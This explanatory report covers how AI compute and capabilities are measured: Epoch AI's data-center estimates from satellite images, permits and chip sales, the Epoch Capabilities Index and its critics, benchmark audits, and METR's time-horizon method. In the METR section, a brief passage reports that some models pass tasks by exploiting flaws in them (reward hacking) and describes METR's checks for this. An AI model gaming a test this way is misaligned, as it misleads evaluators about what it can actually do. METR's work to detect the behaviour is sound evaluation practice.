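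Epoch AI now covers 99 sites, mostly in the United States. Together they have 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computers. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

### Finding a site

Epoch AI learns about most sites from news, company announcements, social media and other databases. For example, it learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. Its analysts then searched satellite images of Madison County for newly cleared land and recognized the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, the analysts also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

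From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, so analysts check for three signs together. AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends outside the building, where it appears as rectangular units with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the building. A substation, which in the United States looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it, connects the site to the grid.

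Images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite are free and frequent. Their pixels are ten meters wide, so they show cleared land and new roofs but not cooling fans. To count fans, analysts need commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. A recent high-resolution image can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

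Permits provide some of the details that the images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so US data centers normally need an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and their capacity. Companies often install enough backup generators to run the whole site, in which case the generators' total capacity is a good guide to the site's peak power. The largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup, so estimates based on generators alone would be too low. Permit applications can also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned.

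Companies sometimes disclose power or chip numbers, but their announcements can overstate how much has been built. In April 2025 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. The Federation of American Scientists checked satellite images and found that the foundations were unfinished that month and the steelwork was still nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But it had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and by April it expected to finish the first phase in December 2026.

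### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment gives a rough idea of its computers' power. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, using specifications for hundreds of products. It then applies two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

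total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

The Omaha building with seven cooling towers has two fans on each tower, each 5.5 meters across, and the model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute equal one cooling tower ton, which removes 4,396 watts of heat. The listed flow is therefore equivalent to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, which is less than 1% above the model's figure.

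However, this match only confirms the cooling capacity. Epoch AI lists each building at the site at 79 MW of IT power, well under half of what the towers could cool. Normal overheads explain little of the difference, so the building probably has a lot of spare cooling. In an entry with seven towers per building, Epoch AI treated water vapor from five of the seven as a sign that the buildings were running close to full capacity. An analyst who ignored spare towers could greatly overestimate the computers' power, even with a correct figure for cooling capacity.

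The next step is to convert power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The server overhead covers processors, memory and networking inside the servers, and the IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers other IT equipment. For chips that Nvidia does not make, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74. With that factor, a site with 100 MW of IT power would have room for about 57,500 chips rated at 1 kilowatt each. If each chip were 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the site would have about 144,000 H100-equivalents. When a company reveals how many chips it has, analysts can run the calculation backwards to estimate the power, which is more reliable than counting fans.

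Usually nobody outside the company knows which chips a data center contains. Epoch AI assumes they are the kind the owner was buying about three months earlier, and this assumption can matter more than the power estimate. In Omaha, Epoch counts the first two buildings as about 44,000 H100-equivalents each and the third as 111,000, although all three have the same IT power.

Estimates of a data center's computing capacity can change greatly when analysts revise their assumptions about its chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a November 2026 cut in the estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, after analysts replaced most of the chips in their original assumption with a mix of other types. The power estimate fell by only 1%.

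The cost model is much simpler. Epoch AI assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networking and $12 billion to land, buildings and utilities. Its 2025 figure of $44 billion was per gigawatt of server power. Dividing that by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives about $39 billion, so the estimate has hardly changed. Because Epoch AI uses the same rate for every site, its cost figures are power figures converted to dollars and cannot show whether one company paid less for its chips than another.

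### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI has six sources on power at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, including direct reports and its own cooling and chip models. Their estimates range from 139 to 190 MW of total facility power per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure. At 190 MW per building, the site's eight buildings would total about 340 MW more than at 147 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now puts the whole site at 824 MW of IT power and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, at a cost of $31.2 billion.

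Analysts made a bigger mistake at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. They mistook its air-cooled condensers, which need a different model, for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW for a single building. The analysts caught the error because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but an error of 50% would have been much harder to spot.

Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For Abilene, the range is about 590 to 1,150 MW. At that rate, about 20 of the 99 sites would be off by more than a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI also tuned its cooling model on the same reference data it uses to check the model, so errors could be larger at sites with unfamiliar equipment.

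Rankings of sites are therefore uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, ranked Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 MW and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis second with 946 MW. Errors of typical size could easily reverse that order. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which puts it first.

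Dates are uncertain too, because a building can look finished before its computers are running. Epoch AI had expected the Abilene site to reach 600 MW on April 1, 2026. Its *Changelog* shows that in April it moved this date to late May, after a post by Oracle, which owns the chips there, implied that only 200 MW was operational.

### How much of the world the hub covers

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the hub covered 46% of the AI computing capacity in operation worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI gets the percentage by comparing the computing power at the hub's sites with the total from its database of chip sales.

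A world total can be estimated by dividing the hub's total by its coverage, so the wide interval for coverage makes the result very uncertain. Each million H100-equivalents in the hub would imply about 2.2 million worldwide at 46% coverage, 1.3 million at 79% and 3.3 million at 30%. The same calculation turns the hub's 15.7 GW of IT power into 34 GW worldwide, with a range of 20 to 52 GW. The power range is only a rough guide because the coverage figure refers to computing power, and sites outside the hub probably have older chips, which use more electricity for the same amount of computing.

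The hub covered only about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity when it opened, so growth in its total overstates global growth. In November 2025, its sites had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of an estimated 15 million worldwide. By the end of March 2026, they had 5.2 million out of 20.2 million, according to Epoch AI. The hub's total had doubled in under five months, while the world total had grown by about a third.

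### Counting chips by their sales

Chip sales are a better basis for a world total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers the main AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia, the largest seller, it splits the AI computing revenue reported each quarter among chip types, based on what executives tell investors, then divides each part by an estimated price to estimate the number sold.

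Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion outside China from its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100. At about $30,000 a chip, that makes 4.2 million chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million for $100 billion, or $25,000 each.

The full model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips, 8% more than Huang's figure, and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell chips, 15% fewer than Huang's 3 million. These estimates are close for a method that relies on guessed prices, but the Hopper comparison is a weaker test than it looks because Epoch AI took Huang's statement into account when it set its prices for 2024 and 2025.

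Estimates for other companies rest on less evidence. Google doesn't disclose how many of its own TPU chips it buys. Analysts estimate the number from the AI revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips, and a price per chip that they estimate from production cost and Broadcom's profit margin. They are least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips. For most chips, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom.

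Sales figures provide a check on the satellite estimates, since data centers can't contain more chips than companies have sold. The check is weak at 46% coverage, because even if Epoch AI had overestimated every site by a factor of two, the hub's total would still be below the total sold. The two databases also share some inputs. Analysts use chip purchases to guess what is in a building, and they estimate some companies' purchases from their buildings. To avoid circular reasoning, Epoch AI uses only purchase data that doesn't depend on building estimates for the hub.

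The sales data also gives the best measure of growth. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence for this is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could reflect a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026, as Epoch AI notes.

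Most of the recent growth probably comes from higher spending rather than better chips. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, 2.2 times as much as a year earlier.

Epoch AI publishes several growth rates that are easy to confuse:

| What is growing | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter | Since 2024 | 9 months |
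| Computing power of the largest data center | Since August 2024 | 7 months |
| IT power of the largest data center | Since mid-2024 | 10 months |
| Performance of the leading AI supercomputer | 2019–2025 | 9 months |

The record for computing power at one site has risen faster than the record for electrical power because newer chips do more computing per watt. The two rates imply that computing per watt improves by about 40% a year. But the seven-month doubling time for computing power is based on only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied the data to reflect its uncertainty, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold growth a year, or a doubling every five to ten months. So there is no good evidence that the largest site is growing faster than the world's supply of chips.

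### Other ways to track data centers

The last row of the table comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's older GPU clusters database. The paper covers over 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, each with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time it started running. It goes back further than the hub and includes much smaller systems, but it relies mainly on company and media reports. The paper estimates that the database captures only 10–20% of global capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database was last updated in March 2026, so it is now mostly useful for history.

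In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that it is hard to work out the number of chips in a data center, their type or their power consumption from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists replied that images are still useful for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. The reply's author had worked on Epoch AI's hub, so it is not an independent assessment. The reply also reports that Epoch AI's estimates for xAI's first Colossus site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. Heim and Pilz seem to be right about images on their own, especially about the type of chip, as the Wuhu revision suggests. Permits and company statements make the hub considerably more accurate than images alone would.

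The research company SemiAnalysis sells a model of about 5,000 facilities worldwide. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026), an industry newsletter article, the model draws on property records, permits, power usage, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images processed with computer vision. It covers about 50 times as many facilities as Epoch AI tracks, but only paying customers can see it, so the public cannot check its estimates site by site.

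In early 2026, SemiAnalysis ranked Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus in the top two places and New Carlisle fourth, while Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first to reach 1 GW. Much of the difference comes from how they define a site. SemiAnalysis counts several campuses as one system if fast networks link them for training, while Epoch AI generally treats buildings more than 10 km apart as separate sites. Google also runs ordinary cloud services on the same campuses, and SemiAnalysis estimated that only about half of the Columbus sites' capacity of over 1 GW was for AI.

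### What the hub misses

The hub only includes sites that should reach roughly 100 MW of IT power when complete, though the threshold is lower outside the United States. Smaller sites get less news coverage and are harder to recognize, but together they could hold a lot of chips. The cooling model does not work on standard Amazon Web Services buildings of any size because they have no obvious fans outside, yet one building can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips are packed more densely.

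It is often unclear who uses a site, because developers rent computing power from cloud companies and the arrangement for a particular building is often secret. Even when the owner is known, the user may be a different company. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and its competitor Anthropic as the user. For a large site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, Epoch AI listed no owner or user until October 2026, when it entered Meta as both and marked the entries as speculative. Estimates of how much computing power one developer has are therefore much less reliable than estimates for a building.

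Even a perfect estimate of capacity does not show how much of it is used to train frontier models. According to Epoch AI, average power consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A developer could also link several sites for one training run, although this is still uncommon.

H100-equivalents also don't fully measure how well chips run trained models, because they reflect arithmetic capacity but not memory or the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

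Companies also change their plans. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI dropped a planned expansion of Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900 MW site. This change would have made a forecast for OpenAI wrong but affected an industry-wide forecast much less.

So far, the hub's forecast dates have tended to be too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW of total facility power during 2026, including New Carlisle in January, Prometheus in May and Abilene in July. Judging by its later figures, New Carlisle passed that mark in about March and Abilene around November 1. Prometheus still appears to be below it, partly because analysts have since excluded six buildings they had wrongly counted. Epoch AI has also moved its expected completion date for Fairwater in Wisconsin from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028. These are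 small errors for construction projects, but if record capacity doubles every seven months, a four-month delay lowers the expected capacity on a given date by about a third.

It is safer to forecast what companies will not build than what they will, because a site takes at least a year to go from empty land to 1 GW. In June 2026, Epoch AI concluded that no data center would have much more computing power than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected the computing power of the largest data center to return to its earlier trend soon afterwards, when Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana were due to be ready. In October, Epoch cut its projection for Cedar Rapids by 39%, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million.

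## Capability indexes that combine many benchmarks

Chips and data centers are inputs, so tracking AI progress also requires measuring what the resulting models can do. No single benchmark can do this for long. In scores published by Epoch AI, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 got 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, which leaves almost no room to show later improvement. It got 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition math problems. That benchmark can't distinguish GPT-4 from much weaker models, but it can show later progress, since GPT-5 got 87% on it in August 2025.

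A capability index links benchmarks through the models that have been tested on more than one of them. For example, if several models have been tested on two math benchmarks, their scores show how much harder one is than the other. Analysts can then place two models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

### How the ECI works

Epoch AI's index is called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and is based on the method that Ho and colleagues published in December 2025. The core is one formula:

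expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, which is its ECI. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. The slope is steep if the tasks are about equally hard, because a model that can do one can probably do most of the others.

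For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 is 5.4 points below that difficulty. For WeirdML, multiplying −5.4 by 0.08 gives −0.43, which the formula converts to an expected score of 39%. The table shows figures from Epoch AI, with an added row for 174, the current record.

| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
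|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | over 99% |

ARC-AGI was better at separating models near 145, but it is useless for comparing today's best models.

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which covers less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They did not use release dates or training compute, so the method does not assume that newer or larger models are better.

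Epoch AI sets the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It has to choose two values because the benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of a point. For example, adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. A gain of one point multiplies a model's odds of success by about 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.23 on ARC-AGI. Because the zero point is arbitrary, ratios of ECI scores are meaningless, and these scores don't show that GPT-5 is "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

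In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it fits the formula, as Álvarez and Barry (2026) explain in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new method produces a range of plausible values for each model, so models can be compared directly. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The switch changed scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average.

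The new method can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. The title of a post by Tim H (2026), *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points to a weakness in this adjustment. On the ECI's curve, 99.9% is 1.5 times as far above the midpoint as 99%, although 100 benchmark questions are hardly enough to distinguish the two scores.

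### Averages, votes and METR's index

Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average of scores on nine benchmarks. The company runs the tests itself, so every model can take the same set and it doesn't need to estimate the benchmarks' difficulties. But in an average, going from 50% to 55% on a benchmark adds as much as going from 94% to 99%, even though the second gain removes five sixths of the remaining failures. On the ECI's curve, the second gain represents an increase in capability about nine times as large. An average also flattens as its benchmarks saturate, and replacing them changes what the average measures.

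Arena converts its visitors' votes into ratings that work like chess ratings. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them, and one with a 200-point lead wins about 76%. The formula is almost the same as the ECI's, with another model in place of the benchmark. A rating gap has a clear meaning, but only as a measure of voters' preferences. If two models both answer correctly, votes will depend on style. Most visitors also can't check an answer to a hard research question. Epoch AI leaves such ratings out of the ECI because the index needs scores between 0 and 1.

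The METR Capability Index (MCI) appears in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a report on how well public models do at work that could speed up AI research. The MCI is a useful check on the ECI, though both are built from test results and can share the weaknesses of such tests.

### Current standings and trend

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, set the ECI record of 174. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Google's best model in late October, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 166.

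According to Epoch AI, the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. The faster growth came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI fitted the faster trend to 13 record-setting models, the last from June 2026. Extended to early November, the trend predicts a score of 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is about five months ahead of the trend, at the upper edge of the interval. GPT-6 Astra was also slightly above the trend. These two models are a reason to watch for another acceleration, but they are weak evidence that one has begun.

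When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method for detecting accelerations still falsely reported one 38% of the time. On real data, the method found that growth in ECI scores became 1.95 times as fast after April 2024. Two further years of records have since followed the faster trend, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Whether the scale has equal steps

Equal changes in ECI scores need not reflect equal changes in capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that going from 130 to 140 on the ECI is the same amount of improvement as going from 160 to 170. Lewis says "accelerating" and "hitting the wall" may therefore describe the scale rather than AI. Epoch AI, however, describes the scale as linear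 in its explanation of the index, so that equal jumps should in theory be equally impressive.

Lewis is right that claims about acceleration require a scale with equal intervals. Ho and colleagues found that METR's time horizons grow roughly exponentially with capability on their scale, so progress that is linear on their scale looks exponential on METR's. Steps in human time are also unequal. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that AI models get from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

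Lewis's next premise, that the ECI's intervals come from the assumed S-shaped curve, is also correct. A rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two only because of the formula. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fit about equally well, so the data don't show which curve is right. On their scale, GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, although many people had found the earlier improvement more impressive. However, data on GPT-3 was sparse, and Lewis concedes that the choice of curve mostly affects small gaps between models.

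Explaining away the 2024 acceleration would require a sizable distortion in the index's scale. For progress to have been steady, a point above roughly 137 would have to represent only about 43% as much capability as a point below it.

Lewis suggests that new benchmarks could have caused a distortion like this. Developers design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. From 2024, many new benchmarks tested math, coding and multi-step reasoning, just when reasoning models arrived. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. This is suggestive at best, because the formula already allows for different slopes. It produces a distortion only if the benchmarks' curves also differ in shape, or if the new tests favor a different mix of skills. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive.

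The best reply I would expect from a defender of the index is to compare developers.

The writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no such break until late 2025. Epoch AI's scores support this. Anthropic's best models gained about 12 points a year from July 2023 to October 2024, 14 a year from then until November 2025, and about 25 a year since.

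If each point above 137 represented less progress than a point below it, correcting for this would straighten the overall trend but make Anthropic's progress appear to slow by about a third after October 2024. So correcting the scale can't make both trends steady. A shift in the mix of skills tested remains a possible explanation, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models and would have gained most from tests that suited such models. Recalculating the ECI with only older benchmarks would be a more direct test. Lewis did not try this, reasoning that having less data could hide a real acceleration.

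Lewis's last premise is that answering test questions is different from being capable. A forecaster can accept this and still use the ECI if it predicts something else of interest. It predicts METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. But time horizons also come from tests, so this is limited evidence about real work.

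Lewis's argument therefore rules out statements such as "AI capability is improving twice as fast" unless they specify the scale. It does not affect statements about order, such as which developer was ahead in a given month, and forecasters can still extend the ECI's trend to predict the next model's score. Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad summary of AI progress, because people care about jobs and income directly.

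### A trial on real work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) concluded in *The Epoch Brief* of October 23 that the models could "not yet" automate the institute.

A trial like this could distinguish between two models with the same ECI. In a hypothetical case, one might average 60% on the 11 tasks and the other 80%.

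That difference would be large. If these tasks were a benchmark with a slope between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the difference would correspond to about 5 to 12 ECI points, or roughly four to eleven months of progress at the current rate. But an average over only 11 tasks is imprecise. If the difference between the two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 to 37 points. The grades would also reflect one employer's standards.

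A gap like this is plausible because two models can reach the same ECI with different strengths. When Epoch AI analyzed benchmark scores in 2025, it found a second pattern besides general capability, strong coding combined with weak vision and math, which it called "Claudiness". Most benchmarks also use tasks with answers that are easy to check, whereas drafting a research article takes judgment about what matters. Equal ECI scores are therefore poor evidence that an employer would find two models equally useful.

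### When training loss and the indexes disagreed

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is another check on the indexes. One version, log-perplexity, is lower when the model gives higher probability to the words that come next. Pretraining loss requires no test questions, and it describes the base model, before the training that teaches it to reason at length.

In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same code from OpenAI's codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times. However, METR found no break in the ECI or the MCI trend at February 2026.

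*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, summarizes an explanation that METR researchers proposed on December 5. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use many output tokens to work through a problem. Both indexes let models use many tokens, so scores can rise through better reasoning even when loss hardly changes. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its full reports.

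The history of reasoning models supports part of this explanation. Kaplan says that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved Anthropic's models on measures including the ECI while barely changing their loss. Loss therefore doesn't reflect some kinds of progress that the indexes capture. But if better reasoning and better base models both raise benchmark scores, gains in reasoning must also have slowed at about the time that base models started improving faster for the explanation to hold. Otherwise the ECI should have accelerated. A simpler possibility is that better prediction of OpenAI's code does little to raise scores on most of the benchmarks in the indexes.

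Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear and the two companies used different data. METR estimates that progress on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI has accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

### Faults in the benchmarks

An index can't be better than the scores that go into it. Epoch AI (2025) examined OSWorld, a popular test of whether AI can operate a computer. Most tasks took fewer than ten steps, many did not require a graphical interface, and success often depended on guessing what an ambiguous instruction meant. The benchmark also changed over time, so scores from different dates were not fully comparable.

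Epoch AI announced a program of benchmark audits in October 2026. In one batch that month, it graded one benchmark as "Verified" and three as "Flawed", and found too little information to judge four others. An audit also fixed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's own benchmark of very hard math problems, according to the headline of a repost of its announcements (*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*).

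Errors in answer keys distort results most near the top of the scale. If 10% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 90%. Without a correction, a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope would place that model only about 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable the model was. Most models score close to zero on new benchmarks at first, and Ho and colleagues think this leads their method to overestimate how hard those benchmarks are.

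Developers can also distort the scores by publishing only flattering results, so Epoch AI runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards. Training a model to do well on particular benchmarks is harder to correct for. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind the best closed ones than their ECI scores suggest.

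## The METR time horizon

Unlike the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon is measured in a familiar unit, human working time, which makes it intuitive but easy to misread. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks in METR's suite that take a human expert two hours.

### Common misreadings

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might work for only half an hour.

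The horizon also doesn't measure how much work an agent can complete. METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or models could work on them in parallel. A typical long task is debugging a complex system where each fix reveals another problem.

METR's tasks are mostly technical, with clear instructions and results that a program can check, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in any job.

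The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Most models behave like this. Fithian and coauthor Drew Nguyen found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at the same task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Rerunning a model after it fails therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests.

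METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

### How METR makes the number

For most of 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI. About four people typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, if two people succeed, one in one hour and the other in four, the result is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable timings and relies on an expert's estimate.

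METR then connects the model to software that lets it use tools and work over many steps, and adjusts this setup on a small set of practice tasks. The model attempts each test task about six to eight times, within limits on time and tokens.

Some models pass a task by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for this with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people review the suspicious runs and change the scores where necessary. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

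Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. This is the ECI's formula with log h in place of the model's capability and log t in place of the benchmark's difficulty.

METR fits h and β to the results. Similar tasks get less weight, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. METR calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of the families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time.

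Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^1.67, or about 1.2 hours. These are roughly the values for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Its slope was unusually shallow. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope on the original suite at roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, which is 0.87 in this formula's units. At that slope, a model with the same 12-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours.

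| Human time for the task | Predicted success, slope 0.6 | Predicted success, slope 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | over 99% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 72% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 26% |

An employer with mostly one-hour tasks would prefer the second model, although both have the same 50% horizon. The bottom row extends the curve beyond the longest task in the suite.

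### From seven months to 3.6

METR reported in its first paper, in March 2025, that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fit the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, in which the doubling time would have kept shrinking.

METR (2026) released version 1.1 in January, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53. The new version has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had human timings for only five of them. The additions made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

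The changes also made progress look faster. The time horizons of the two GPT-4 versions that METR retested fell by 35% and 57%, to about three and a half minutes each, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower early values and higher recent ones shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

| Task suite | Period | Doubling time |
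|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | since 2019 | 196 days |
| Version 1.0 | since 2023 | 165 days |
| Version 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days |
| Version 1.0 | since 2024 | 109 days |
| Version 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 update | recent models | about 110 days |

The estimated doubling time depends more on the starting year than on the task suite. The starting year also explains a discrepancy between accounts of the chart. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original doubling time as four months, which is close to the version 1.1 rate since 2023, but the March 2025 paper's headline figure was seven months.

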